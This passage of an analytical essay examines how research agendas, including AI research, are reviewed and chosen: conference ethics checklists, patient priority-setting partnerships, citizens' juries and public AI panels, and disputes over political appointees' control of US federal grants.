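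NeurIPS also refuses some topics, such as research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal. This rule gives a student who hopes to publish there a reason to work on something else, but it hardly affects a military laboratory that never meant to publish.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language technology, has a similar system. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* defines a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. This definition keeps the number of cases manageable, but it gives reviewers little basis for objecting to a practice that everyone follows. If most speech laboratories trained their models on recordings without the speakers' permission, another paper that did so would fall within the norms. The guidelines add that norms evolve, but reviewers would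 have to wait for the norms to change before they could treat the practice as a substantial issue.

Reviewers can be as careless with forms as authors. Alikhani and Prabhakaran (*ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, 2024) complain that the great majority of flagged papers have no proper explanation for the flag. Some reviewers flag a paper and then write "No ethical concerns" in the box for their reasons.

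### The EMNLP checklists

ACL's checklist has 23 questions, which authors answer with "yes", "no" or "not applicable". EMNLP, one of its conferences, published the completed checklists for papers accepted in 2025. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (Jinnath and Zhao, 2026) covers all 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers in the main track and Findings, a second track for papers that often make a narrower contribution.

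Their two best-known results need some explanation. In the main track, 44.9 per cent of the justifications for answering "no" were poor, and 53 per cent of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work.

The first comes from 2,074 cases in which authors had to justify a "no". Jinnath and Zhao called an answer inadequate if it had ten words or fewer. By this standard, 721 answers were too brief and 213 were empty. But they did not judge what the answers said, and a short answer can be good. One explanation they reproduce as an example, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words and would fail. The empty answers, about 10 per cent of the total, are clearer failures.

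The second figure concerns the question "Did you discuss any potential risks of your work?" Jinnath and Zhao do not define "dismissing" risks, but they report only 223 "no" answers, or 12 per cent of the 1,809 main-track papers. Most of the 53 per cent must therefore have answered "not applicable", which requires no justification. Some may have been lazy, and others may have written about grammar or the statistics of word order and seen no risk to discuss. The figure shows that about half the authors did not claim to have discussed risks, but not how many of them should have.

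Authors who answered "yes" may not have done much better. Jinnath and Zhao found that some cited limitations sections that covered only technical shortcomings as discussions of risks. Authors have some reason to answer "yes" even when it is inaccurate, since an earlier study of ACL checklists found that papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted.

Contradictions are better evidence of carelessness because they do not depend on the length of an answer or on anyone's opinion of the risks. For example, some authors said they had not used or created any data, code or models, and then said they had documented them. At least one such contradiction appears in 15.5 per cent of main-track checklists. The paper's abstract gives the share as 6 per cent without explaining the difference.

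Jinnath and Zhao recommend a form that disables questions that no longer apply, which would prevent such contradictions. They also recommend a minimum word count for each justification. This would prevent empty boxes, but authors could easily meet the minimum without giving a real justification.

### Early and late review

A review before funding and a review before publication have nearly opposite strengths.

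| | Before funding | Before publication |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | The funder can withhold the money, and the team can still change its question | The conference can refuse the paper, but the team has already done the work |
| Information | A plan and some guesses about its effects | The finished method, data and results |
| Cost | Every selected team writes a statement and waits for the panel | Only flagged papers get a full ethics review, but reviewers have little time |

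Early review has much more influence over which research gets done. The tutoring team could still design its system around a teacher, but the researcher who had already collected data could not act on the panel's advice. Rejecting a paper may not even keep a dangerous method private, because NeurIPS, for example, allows authors to post their papers online before review. Late review is more useful for deciding what else to release. Reviewers can ask authors to restrict access to a dataset, or to warn a company about a security flaw before publishing an attack on its product.

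Reviewers who see a project late know more about its effects but can change less, which is the Collingridge dilemma on the scale of a single project. A grant panel can only guess whether nurses will trust a clinic's AI model too much, but a conference reviewer can read how often they followed bad advice in the trial. The obvious response is to review projects more than once. The ESR planned to ask researchers for a short update in their annual reports to the funder. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) argues that ethics committees should review completed research as well as approve it in advance.

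The number of reviewers needed limits both kinds of review. NeurIPS had 396 ethics reviewers in 2023. To give each of that year's 13,321 submissions two ethics reviews, it would have needed more than 5,300, each reading five papers. The ESR's fifteen panellists read about five seed proposals each. At that rate, a funder with 4,000 proposals would need about 1,700 professors. Bernstein and colleagues think trained staff could screen out low-risk proposals, leaving the professors about half to read.

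The European Union put every proposal in line for funding under Horizon 2020, its research programme for 2014 to 2020, through an ethics procedure, according to *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*. Applicants filled in a checklist, and in one part of the programme staff separated out the proposals that raised no immediate concerns. At least two outside experts screened the others, and the most serious cases received a fuller assessment.

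A funder that wants to influence which research happens does better to review proposals than finished papers. This may also take less work, since one grant can lead to several papers. But a funder has no control over research it does not fund, while a conference can review papers from any university or company that submits them.

### Box-ticking and motivation

Dawson and colleagues warn that ethics review has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, who see it as an obstacle. The EMNLP checklists lend this some support, and the ESR can have the same problem. One engineer who had to reply to the panel more than once described the last round as "busy work", because the questions were never going to change the design and the panel only wanted an answer.

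Baum distinguishes extrinsic measures, which use rules or incentives to make AI researchers pursue beneficial work whether or not they want to, from intrinsic measures, which encourage them to want to. Baum thinks intrinsic measures are at least as important, partly because researchers' own motivation can determine whether extrinsic measures succeed.

The ACL checklist relies almost entirely on extrinsic motivation. The conference can make authors fill in the form but usually doesn't reply, so an author who thinks hard about risks gets no more out of it than one who types "N/A". The ESR also begins with outside pressure, since applicants want the money, but they know that two professors will read what they write. One engineer's team spent two hours thinking up harmful uses for its technology because it did not want to look foolish in front of the panel. This pressure is still external, but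 it makes people think. A medical researcher said that the process had "started that spark" of interest in research ethics, which is closer to what Baum means by intrinsic motivation.

A good argument for compulsory forms, despite the charge of box-ticking, is that voluntary review reaches only the researchers who already care, as Bernstein and colleagues point out. The others may need it most. Forms may also change habits gradually. Only one of the 100 influential papers that Birhane and colleagues studied, the newest from 2019, discussed its potential for harm. In the main track of EMNLP 2025, nearly half the authors claimed on a form that they had discussed risks. The two samples come from different conferences, and a claim on a form is not the same as a discussion in a paper, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the requirements have had some effect.

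Some questions on a form also require more motivation from authors than others. Even a bored author can give a useful answer to "Did an ethics board approve your data collection?", because somebody can check it. An answer to "What could go wrong if your method works?" is useful only if the author makes an effort. Conferences could keep the checklist for questions with checkable answers and save open-ended questions for projects where a person will read the answer and respond.

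Many AI researchers probably already have some motivation to consider the ethics of their work, since two thirds of those in the UCL survey accepted that developers should answer for what their systems do. The ESR's interviewees mostly asked for more guidance, including examples, training and more specific questions. One medical researcher wanted the panel to help decide whether a project's benefits outweighed its ethical problems. To do that regularly, the panel would have to judge each project's value, which it now leaves largely to the funder's merit review.

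## Public and stakeholder participation

Participation in research decisions means that people other than researchers, funders and their advisers take part. For example, an ethics panel of professors could ask rural patients what they think of the clinic model instead of guessing. Participation covers very different activities. A funder may report that it involved the public whether it sent patients a leaflet or let them choose which projects to fund.

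The main difference between the two is how much power the funder gives up. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, who had advised the US government on city planning, described citizen participation as a ladder of eight rungs, with manipulation at the bottom and citizen control at the top. Five levels are enough to compare research decisions:

| Level | What the clinic model's funder does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
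| Informing | Announces the grant and explains it to patients | The funder |
| Consulting | Asks patients which problems matter most to them | The funder |
| Advising | Meets a panel of patients regularly and replies to its comments | The funder, which has to give reasons |
| Sharing power | Gives patients half the votes on the grant committee | Both |
| Deciding | Lets patients allocate a fixed sum | The patients |

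People's influence on research also depends on what they are deciding. Patients with half the votes on the design of the model's screens have no say in whether the clinics needed a model. A simple survey could give patients more influence if the funder ran it before setting its priorities and acted on the answers.

### What different participants can represent

People affected by a problem know things about it that others don't. A rural patient might point out that advice given at five o'clock to see a doctor that day is useless because the last bus leaves at four. Such patients can describe living with the problem, but they can't claim to be neutral about how much funding it should get.

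Organised interests include charities, professional bodies, trade unions and companies. A nurses' union can speak for its members if they chose its leaders, and it has staff who can lobby a funder for years. But an organisation also has interests of its own, such as raising money or selling a product.

According to *Patient and public involvement* (2019), the main reason to involve the general public in decisions about research or policy is to bring some impartiality to debates that people with vested interests often dominate. Randomly chosen citizens, like jurors in a criminal trial, should arrive without a fixed position. They can suggest what the wider public might think after hearing the evidence, but they may lack relevant experience, such as having visited a rural clinic.

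A funder that wants to know which problems in rural care need research should start with patients and nurses. If it has to divide money between rural care and cancer, both groups of patients have a stake in the result, so a panel of randomly chosen citizens has a better claim to decide.

### How the James Lind Alliance chooses ten questions

Health research has the most experience of involving affected people in choosing research questions. *Patients’, clinicians’ and the research communities’ priorities for treatment research* (2015) describes a study published in 2000 that compared research on arthritis of the knee with what patients and clinicians wanted. Most published studies of treatments were drug trials, but patients and clinicians had little enthusiasm for these and wanted better evidence on physiotherapy, surgery and ways of coping with the disease.

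The James Lind Alliance, a British nonprofit initiative founded in 2003, tries to correct such mismatches. It helps patients, carers and clinicians to form a priority setting partnership, usually for one health condition. Staley, Crowe and colleagues (2020), in *What happens after James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships?*, describe the steps:

1. The partnership forms a steering group of patients, carers and clinicians, with an adviser from the alliance.
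2. It runs a survey to collect questions that people want research to answer.
3. It sorts the replies into a longlist of 40 to 70 questions.
4. It checks that existing research has not already answered them, and uses a second survey to cut the list to between 20 and 30.
5. Patients, carers and clinicians meet at a workshop and agree on a top ten.
6. The partnership publishes the top ten and the shortlist.
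7. It tries to persuade funders and researchers to act on them.
8. It monitors what happens.

The check against existing evidence shows which questions are still unanswered and so need research. If patients ask whether a drug is safe in pregnancy and good trials have already answered the question, they need a leaflet or a better-informed doctor instead.

The method is fairly cheap to run centrally. When Staley and colleagues wrote, the alliance's secretariat had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff. But each partnership must also raise its own money, which can't come from anyone with a commercial interest in the topic. By 2026 the alliance had supported more than 200 partnerships, according to *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* (2026).

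Most partnerships deal with a single condition, so they avoid the hardest comparisons. Patients with asthma can rank questions about asthma, but their list doesn't help a funder choose between asthma and tinnitus. The same would be true in AI. A partnership on rural care could show whether patients worry more about diagnosis or transport, but not whether rural care deserves more money than AI safety research.

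### Whether funders followed the lists

Staley and colleagues knew of no formal audit of how many of the priorities had received funding, so in 2019 they interviewed 20 people with experience of 25 partnerships. Most had led or taken part in a partnership, and the rest included researchers and a public funder.

Some lists led directly to research. The partnership on mild to moderate hearing loss identified nine funded projects that addressed its priorities. After several partnerships put incontinence in their top tens, the charities Parkinson's UK and Marie Curie joined others to fund research on it. When a public funder asked for a survey of health service practice on continence in disabled children, parents pointed out that it would miss what families did themselves. The researchers added families' own practices to their application and won the grant, and two of the parents helped lead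 the study.

However, the lists seem to have had little effect on what individual researchers wanted to study. Staley and colleagues heard of nobody who had changed their plans to take up a priority or dropped a subject because it was missing from a list. Researchers mostly cited the top ten to strengthen the case for a study they already had in mind. This is the same problem as renaming old work to qualify for an earmark. Twenty interviews could easily have missed a few researchers who changed their plans, but if the lists had redirected many people, somebody would probably have mentioned it.

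Partnerships also lost influence when they passed their lists on. One partnership on young people's mental health asked how parenting styles affect the results of treatment. Funders took this to mean how parents' own mental illness affects their children, a subject with plenty of research already. In another case, a funder wrote a call without consulting the partnership and worded it so poorly that nobody could propose a suitable project.

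Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance…*, provide better figures for childhood cancers. They collected details of 452 studies that 30 British funders supported between January 2020 and July 2025, at a cost of almost £113 million. One researcher matched the aims of each study to the partnership's 23 priorities, and a second independently checked a fifth of the studies and agreed with the first 88 per cent of the time.

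| Priority | Studies | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| Effective and kinder treatments | 365 | £94.2 million |
| Causes and prevention of cancer | 73 | £16.6 million |
| Causes, prevention and detection of relapse | 44 | £9.6 million |
| Emotional support for children and families | 3 | £0.4 million |
| A better experience in hospital | 0 | £0 |

The amounts overlap because one study can serve several priorities. Five of the 23 priorities received nothing, including a better experience in hospital, which children had ranked first. The children wanted things like better food, internet access, toys and open visiting.

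A hospital can buy toys without a research grant, so the lack of studies on that priority may matter less than it seems. The lack of research on moving patients from children's to adult services is more worrying, because hospitals can't buy a good ready-made solution. Seventeen of the funders that Bish and colleagues approached declined or did not reply, so the team may have missed some relevant studies.

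These figures measure only how well the research matched the list, not the list's influence on the research. The partnership began its survey only in 2020, so some of the grants are older than the priorities. The top priority was also extremely broad. All 452 studies matched at least one priority, so the list ruled out none of them and gives a funder little reason to change what it funds.

Funders may not have seen any need to change. Representatives of 16 organisations met after the partnership ended, and what they thought they were funding largely matched what they thought should be funded.

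Lists can have more effect when the people who write them also do the research. In 2015 a network of specialists in children's emergency medicine in the UK and Ireland drew up research priorities from its members' suggestions, without involving patients or families. Its members have since studied most of them in trials and other research across several hospitals. That is a much better record than the children's cancer list has so far, but the specialists may have listed what they already wanted to study.

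Patients' lists of research priorities need funders' support. Edinburgh Neuroscience's *NIHR James Lind Alliance Priority Setting Partnerships (rolling call)* explains that the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Research now runs a standing call for studies that address the alliance's priorities. The call gives researchers a direct reason to work on those priorities. But large health funders in the UK, Canada and the United States do not appear to report what share of their research meets priorities that patients identified, according to *Identifying Common Patient‐Oriented Priorities for Child and Adolescent Health Research and Care* (2025). Without that figure, patients can't easily tell whether a funder has kept its promises.

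### Citizens' juries on research

In a citizens' jury, a small group of people hear evidence, question experts and discuss what they learn before making recommendations. Gooberman-Hill, Horwood and Calnan (2008), in *Citizens' juries in planning research priorities*, studied a Bristol jury asked to identify local priorities for health and social care research.

Twenty members of the public served as jurors in 2006. They met 11 times over 16 weeks and finished by writing a report, supported by an oversight panel and a steering group. Gooberman-Hill and colleagues audio-recorded every session, observed and filmed five, and received feedback forms from 16 jurors.

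The jurors were engaged and committed, possibly because they believed they could shape future research. Their discussions included both tension and harmony, which Gooberman-Hill and colleagues consider essential to deliberation. A group that never disagrees may not have examined the choices properly.

A jury of 20 people cannot include every community in a city, and people with small children or night shifts may be unable to attend 11 sessions. If the jury meets after a funder has chosen its themes, the jurors can change only details. A shorter process would cost less and suit more people, but leave jurors less time to learn.

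*Informing research priorities for distributed acoustic sensing* (2026) describes a more recent citizen panel on a technology that detects vibrations along fibre-optic cables. The term "research priorities" confused the participants. The organisers had considered teaching them how academic research works, but decided to listen to their concerns and translate these into priorities afterwards.

This meant the participants didn't have to learn research methods, but it gave the researchers a great deal of power over the result. The participants may also have taken "priority research areas" to mean good uses of the technology. If so, they could have worried about surveillance and still not voted for research on preventing it. The organisers concluded that nobody should treat the final ranking as fixed, and that they needed the discussions to understand why people had voted as they did.

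The funder of the clinic model could avoid some of this confusion by asking patients separate questions about what they want, what they fear and what they would like researchers to find out.

### Public panels on AI

British organisations have run several public discussions of AI, mostly about how to govern or use it. Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have more say over data and AI, convened the People's Panel on AI in November 2023. Eleven members of the public attended events around the UK government's AI Safety Summit and recommended what governments and others should do about AI. The panel did not allocate research funding or rank research projects.

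In March 2024, Connected by Data (2024) reported that the panel was still having a "ripple effect" on policy discussions. It based this on an event with eight speakers, all of whom had convened, joined, delivered or advised the panel. They were well placed to notice its influence but also had reasons to see it favourably. Even if they were right, influence on policy discussions does not show that the panel changed any budgets.

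Public Voices in AI, a larger programme funded by Responsible AI UK, ran from April 2024 to March 2025. Besides the UCL survey of researchers, it included a national survey of more than 3,500 people, a review of over 300 existing studies, and work by community researchers in Belfast, Brixton and Southampton. The programme aimed to ensure that AI development, use, policy and research take account of public voices, according to its publication *How to build the AI-enabled society that different members of the public want*.

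Six members of the public advised the programme at regular online meetings. According to Connected by Data's *Public Voices in AI*, they discussed which examples of AI to use in the survey and which communities the planned research had missed. They also commented on early plans for a digital centre of government. The programme paid for four projects led by organisations such as the Migrants' Rights Network and the Workers' Observatory.

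Of these British exercises, this one came closest to changing research spending, because some money went to work led by community organisations. But that money came from a programme about participation, and there is no sign that the advice changed how much Britain spends on medical AI, military AI or larger language models.

The third exercise consisted of two one-day workshops in September 2024, with 21 people in Liverpool and 19 in Cambridge. *AI and the Missions for Government* (Harris, Kinsella and Mendez-Sayer, 2024) reports that the groups broadly reflected the UK population in age, gender, income, ethnicity and other characteristics, and that each participant received £180. The participants discussed AI in health, education, policing and energy with specialists from four universities.

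Participants wanted AI to reduce paperwork and give nurses, teachers and police officers more time with people. They were happy for it to help experts make decisions, but not to replace the experts. Some of their hopes, such as faster drug development or earlier diagnosis, could guide research. But the organisers had asked about uses of AI in public services and the safeguards those uses would need, and the findings went to a policy group at the University of Cambridge. Here too there is no sign that any research budget changed.

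A panel of nine citizens in Greater Manchester came closer to influencing the choice of research. According to Manchester Metropolitan University, they received two days of training in data, AI and ethics, then questioned businesses and researchers who pitched ideas or products to them. If a funder attended such a session before awarding a grant, the citizens could influence which project it chose.

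### What companies asked the public

AI companies have held consultations that look more powerful. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic then trained a language model to follow the resulting rules, in an experiment called Collective Constitutional AI. That year OpenAI also offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow.

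Anthropic's participants affected a real model, which is more than most public panels achieve. But they were asked only how a model should behave, so they could say that a chatbot should be careful with medical advice, but not that Anthropic should study rural triage instead of computer programming. OpenAI's grants did pay for research, but OpenAI chose the subject.

These exercises are therefore weak precedents for public control of a research agenda. A company can let the public write rules for a chatbot without giving up a project, moving a researcher or delaying a product, but letting the public allocate even 5 per cent of its research computing would take that computing away from someone inside the company.

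*Going public* (2023), which combines a literature review with interviews about commercial AI laboratories, identifies another difficulty, which is that a laboratory must understand how and where people will use its system to use participatory methods effectively. A team building a system for a clinic knows to invite nurses and patients. A company training a general model has thousands of possible contexts to consider, and a team working on a new training method may have no particular users in mind. For such research, a panel of randomly selected citizens makes more sense than trying to find the affected group.

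### Lay people and technical questions

Most people can't judge whether a new training method will work, so critics of public participation conclude that the public shouldn't choose research. Few supporters, however, want the public to make that judgement. In medicine, for example, patients can explain which symptoms make daily life hardest, while researchers estimate the chance of treating them.

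People can also learn more than critics expect. The Scottish Learning Disabilities Observatory's *Research Voices* describes a citizens' jury in which people with learning disabilities discussed health research in depth. The organisers adapted the process and recommended more time for one-to-one help with difficult information. If these jurors could deliberate about research with suitable support, a funder can't justify excluding the public merely because the subject is complicated.

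The objection is stronger for basic research. One partnership leader told Staley and colleagues that patients would never raise some scientific questions that could be essential to medical progress. For example, few patients with an inherited disease would have asked Thomas Hunt Morgan to breed fruit flies. Sensibly, none of the charities in the study had decided to fund only the alliance's priorities. A funder could give patients real power over part of its budget and keep another part for questions that only specialists would think to ask.

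### Participation without influence

A public panel can make an already settled decision look democratic, which critics call participation washing. This can happen even when the organisers are honest, because their choice of topic can influence the outcome.

The workshops in Liverpool and Cambridge show how this can happen. Many participants spontaneously mentioned job losses at the start. The organisers then gave each group a list of current issues drawn from the Labour Party's manifesto and policy papers. Participants could add their own issues, but Harris and colleagues report that the focus on public services shifted discussion away from general worries about jobs. That focus was reasonable for a dialogue about public services, but it would be misleading to cite the results as evidence that people accepted the effects of AI on employment.

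Healthcare Improvement Scotland's *Citizens' jury* guidance requires whoever commissions a jury to follow the jury's recommendations or explain why not. A funder can still reject good advice under this rule, but it can't ignore the report without explanation. The rule works better if the funder also says in advance which decision the jury will affect and how much money is involved. If the funder can't name a decision, it should call the event research or education and not promise participants any influence.

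Lay members of a committee can still have little influence. *UK research funding bodies' views towards public participation in health-related research decisions* (2014) reports interviews with funders, only two of which had lay members on their grant committees at the time. Two others had tried including them and stopped. Committees with lay members had only one or two, who often played a less active role than the experts.

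Discussions can also take place far from the people who make decisions. *Expanding the Visibility of Public Voice on AI* (Connected by Data, 2026) contrasts a symposium on participatory AI, which had more than 90 presentations, with the international AI Impact Summit a few days later. It estimates that direct testimony from people affected by AI made up less than 1 per cent of what summit delegates might have encountered. This is one organisation's impression, but it suggests that a lack of public panels is not the main problem.

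### Loud groups and convenient ones

Organised patients have an advantage even in a process designed for everyone. The same person led partnerships on eczema and on cellulitis, a skin infection. The Eczema Society could keep pressing funders after the first list came out, but cellulitis had no organisation of its own, and its partnership lost momentum. A funder that responds to persistent lobbying will therefore favour conditions with a good charity, whether or not they cause more suffering.

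Choosing participants by convenience can also distort who takes part. In *Involving citizens in priority setting for public health research*, Rawson, Castro‐Sánchez and colleagues (2017) asked people at a university's public festival to vote on six themes for infection research. They collected 491 votes in two days, but festival-goers probably like research more than most people do. The six advisers to Public Voices in AI had all taken part in public discussions of AI before, which helped them give useful advice but also made them less typical of the public.

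Random selection reduces both problems but can still leave out small groups. If a group makes up a share *s* of the population, the chance that a random panel of *n* people includes none of its members is

(1 − *s*)ⁿ.

A randomly selected panel of 20, the size of the Bristol jury, has a 36 per cent chance of including no one from a group that makes up 5 per cent of the population. With a panel of 11, the chance is 57 per cent. Organisers can reserve places for a few characteristics, such as age and ethnicity, but not for every disease or language. They can also pay people to attend and seek out those who would never answer an invitation. The Ada Lovelace Institute (2025), for example, relied on community researchers to reach people whom AI research often overlooks.

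Surveys reach far more people than panels do, but they have similar gaps. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 papers reporting public surveys about AI. The median survey had 607 participants, so a group making up 1 per cent of the population would supply about six. Fourteen papers claimed to have representative samples but used the word inconsistently. In 38 of the 44, the researchers did not seek participants' feedback while designing the survey, and only six papers had an author from the global South.

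Poor survey methods can produce wrong results for minorities even when the national average looks fine. Tahaei and colleagues cite two British surveys of smoking among Bangladeshi women, one of which found a rate of 1 per cent and the other 6 per cent. The surveys showed no such discrepancy for the white European majority. If surveys can disagree this much about a simple fact like whether somebody smokes, a funder should be wary of a single figure for what a minority thinks about AI.

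Tahaei and colleagues also object that most surveys treat people as sources of data. Surveys belong on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder, consultation, and respondents usually have no say in the questions or in what happens to the answers. The researchers want affected communities to help design surveys, which could reveal missing options in time to add them. For example, someone who would rather have an ambulance than a model for the clinic can't say so if the form lists only kinds of model.

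Funders may want to use AI to do all this more cheaply. Garry, Tomlinson and Lohan (2025), in *The potential role of AI in research priority setting exercises*, think that tools such as ChatGPT could complement conventional exercises, which are expensive and often miss people who are hard to reach. A language model could sort thousands of survey replies into a longlist. But if its training data contained little about Bangladeshi women's priorities, its predictions of those priorities would repeat the gaps in the surveys. Heidari and Mohseni welcome AI that combines preferences and proposes research agendas, but think the shortcomings of current practice are a reason to include more people in the deliberation rather than replace it.

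## Who has the authority to decide

A funder can use panels, surveys and language models to learn what people want, but someone still has to make a decision that binds other people. *Legitimacy* is the quality that gives those people reason to accept the decision even when they disagree with it.

Whether a decision is legitimate is a separate question from whether it is good. Suppose a health minister funds the clinic model because her brother owns the company that will build it. Even if the model saves hundreds of lives, the teams that lost have no reason to accept how she made the decision. Suppose instead that a committee with legal authority compares the proposals by published rules, answers objections and picks a model that turns out to be useless. The losing teams were right about the model, but they had good reason to accept the decision and apply again next year.

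The philosopher David Estlund uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that someone should be in charge because they know better. A doctor may know that a patient ought to give up cigarettes without having any right to take them away. Results still matter, because people have less reason to continue accepting a procedure that keeps funding useless projects.

How much legitimacy a decision needs also depends on who bears its effects. A donor who pays for a language app hardly needs anyone's permission, but a laboratory whose experiment could start an epidemic endangers people who never agreed to the risk.

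### How far expertise goes

Scientists have the best claim to judge whether a method will work, since an election can't settle technical questions such as whether a trial has enough patients. *The Wrong Gatekeeper*, an essay from CSPO, a research centre at Arizona State University, accepts that scientific institutions have made mistakes. But it argues that these mistakes don't make a political appointee competent to judge a virology proposal or a climate model.

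Research on detecting online disinformation shows the limits of this claim. A panel of scientists might think such research obviously worth funding, since AI researchers and the British public both put disinformation among the harms that worried them most. But when President Donald Trump changed the rules for federal grants in 2025, one of his stated reasons was that NSF had paid for AI "censorship tools" for social media.

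Suppose a program reads 10,000 posts, of which 100 are false. It catches 90 of the false posts but flags 5 per cent of the true ones, or 495. Experts can work out that about 85 per cent of the flagged posts are true, and they may be able to improve the program. But they can't work out from their training how many true posts it is worth suppressing to catch one false post, or whether a government should pay for the program.

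Scientists can also mistake their own values for professional standards. NSF has long asked reviewers to consider a project's benefits to society as well as its scientific merit. CSPO points out that these benefits include national security, racial equity, religious liberty and rural prosperity, and that scientific expertise can't rank them. It argues that research institutions often treated diversity requirements as ordinary administration but conservative values as political interference.

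*Science for the People*, an essay in the conservative magazine The American Mind, goes further and argues that, outside a tiny subfield, scientists can't show rigorously that public money does the most good when spent on the projects they favour. This is true, but politicians can't show it either. The essay's better point is that voters can remove politicians but not anonymous reviewers, who answer to nobody outside their field.

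The essay also criticizes peer review for rewarding small improvements and enforcing consensus. It proposes instead to pay curious people full-time salaries for half-time jobs and let them use the remaining hours as they like. It gives no figures showing that this would lead to more discoveries, and the idea suits AI research poorly because free time alone is not enough to train a large model.

Scientists who want to govern themselves also have to police one another. *The New Republic of Science*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that ethics review has become less substantive in recent decades and now mostly checks compliance. Careless answers on conference checklists give this claim some support.

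Expertise therefore gives scientists authority over methods and a strong claim to be heard about feasibility and danger, but much less authority over what the research is for.

### The president's say over grants

An elected government can reply that voters chose it and can dismiss it. Trump made this kind of claim in an executive order of 7 August 2025, *Improving Oversight of Federal Grantmaking* (Federal Register, 2025), which describes tax revenue as something the government holds in trust for the American people. Its main terms are:

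- Political appointees approve calls for proposals. Before an agency makes an award, they or their delegates also discuss the applications with the review panel or agency staff.
- Appointees must use their "independent judgment" and not routinely defer to anyone's recommendations. Peer review can continue, but only as advice.
- Awards must, where applicable, "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities".
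- No award may support racial preferences, the denial that sex is binary, illegal immigration, or anything else that compromises public safety or promotes "anti-American values".
- Appointees review existing grants every year. Agencies add terms that let them end a grant when it no longer advances their priorities or the national interest.

The order applies only as far as other laws allow. It covers discretionary grants, which agencies choose to award, but not money that the law distributes by formula. At least one expert in the field must review each scientific proposal, although that person can be the agency's own programme officer.

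Some of the order's stated reasons have little to do with party politics. They include research results that nobody can reproduce, high administrative costs at universities, and application forms so complicated that they favor applicants with lawyers. The order also tells agencies to spread grants beyond "a select group of repeat players".

*Trump Gives Political Appointees Final Say on Grants* (Zhang, 2025) reports that, according to NSF staff, political review had already begun at the agency. On 29 May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and more than 40 agencies proposed writing similar requirements into government-wide regulations. The rule would also restrict research collaboration with foreigners and give agencies more power to suspend or end grants, according to the law firm Debevoise's summary, *OMB Proposes Significant Changes to Federal Grant Administration*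 (2026). OMB's official summary, *Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance* (2026), gives transparency, accountability and the prevention of waste as the reasons for the proposal.

The proposal drew almost half a million responses, according to Roll Call's *Critics mount offensive against change to federal grant rules* (2026). Thousands of researchers, including several Nobel laureates, objected that it would politicise science, as Kovac (2026) reported in *House passes stopgap bill that pauses changes to federal science grant-making process*.

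Congress then blocked the rule until 11 December 2026 as part of a temporary spending law. The Senate passed the law by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, and Trump signed it on 2 September, according to Nonprofit Brief's *The Grant Rule Freeze Is Now Law* (2026). An advocacy page, *Urge Congress to Block the OMB Rule and Support Science*, warned that none of the proposed funding bills would extend the block.

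The block covers OMB's proposed rule but not the August 2025 order. The American Institute of Biological Sciences' *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* reports that NSF has dropped the parts of its draft guidance that rested solely on the proposed rule. Other agencies are still writing parts of the rule into their policies.

### Mandates and accountability

Supporters call this civilian control of science. The American Mind argues that named officials should be responsible for grants because they answer to the president and Congress and, through them, to the public, so voters will know whom to blame if a programme wastes money.

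In *White House Issues Executive Order on Oversight of Federal Grants*, Seger (2025) wrote for FASEB, a federation of biology societies, that the order was the latest attempt to subvert peer review. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities argues in *Congress Should Block OMB Grantmaking Rule Permanently to Rein In Administration Abuses* (2026) that an appointee could claim to reject an application for failing to advance the president's priorities when the real reason was to punish the applicant for disagreeing with him.

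The order doesn't require appointees to publish their reasons, which weakens the supporters' argument about blame, because voters can't punish an official for rejecting a grant they have never heard of. CSPO wants agencies to publish the legal purpose of a programme, the expert advice they received and the reasons for their decision. Officials who overrule scientists would have to state that they were making a policy judgement.

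Like the president, Congress has a mandate from voters, and it creates and funds the agencies. An official who cites the president's election as a reason to withhold funding that Congress required is overriding the decision of other elected representatives. The law professor Samuel Bagenstos, in the Ford School of Public Policy's *The unitary executive assault*, agrees that science policy is political, but objects that the administration has refused to fund research on subjects such as health disparities even where Congress specifically required it.

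### The same rules under another president

The order's procedure would work equally well for a president with opposite values. Suppose the clinic team wants to recruit extra Black patients to test whether its model underestimates their pain. One president's appointee might reject the plan because it uses race to choose participants, while the next president's appointee might reject a plan that didn't recruit them, and both could say they were advancing the president's priorities.

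Even opponents of the present order share one of its goals, which is to spread grants among more scientists and institutions. Carrie Wolinetz, a former NIH official, told Zhang (2025) that she agreed with this goal, and added, "before it became anathema, we called that equity."

CSPO warns that a future Democratic administration could use the same powers, so that the questions scientists may ask would change every four years. If a project spans two presidential elections, and each has a 50 per cent chance of producing a government that would cancel it, the project has a 25 per cent chance of surviving both. A team that expects this will probably choose a shorter or less controversial project.

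CSPO would prefer Congress to state the purposes of research programmes more precisely, with help from a revived office of technology assessment and public deliberation. When laws are vague, agencies can add their own values and the next administration can reverse them. But precise laws help only if somebody enforces them, as Bagenstos's complaint shows.

### Research inside companies

These grant rules don't apply to a company that pays for its own research. The company can fairly argue that it should choose what to study because it spends its own money and bears the cost of failed experiments. This argument is good when the research is for a speech program that customers can refuse to buy. It is much weaker for research on using AI to build more powerful AI, because an accident could harm people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

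A company's choices can also direct other people's research. Heidari and Mohseni discuss the large set of mathematical results that OpenAI released in October 2026, many with proofs that a computer can check. They classify such results as verified but not understood until mathematicians can explain them and extend the methods. Mathematicians who do that work will be studying problems that a company selected. Heidari and Mohseni approve of companies that release results openly and pay for efforts to understand them, but they acknowledge that the norms of the scientific community don't bind companies the way they bind universities.

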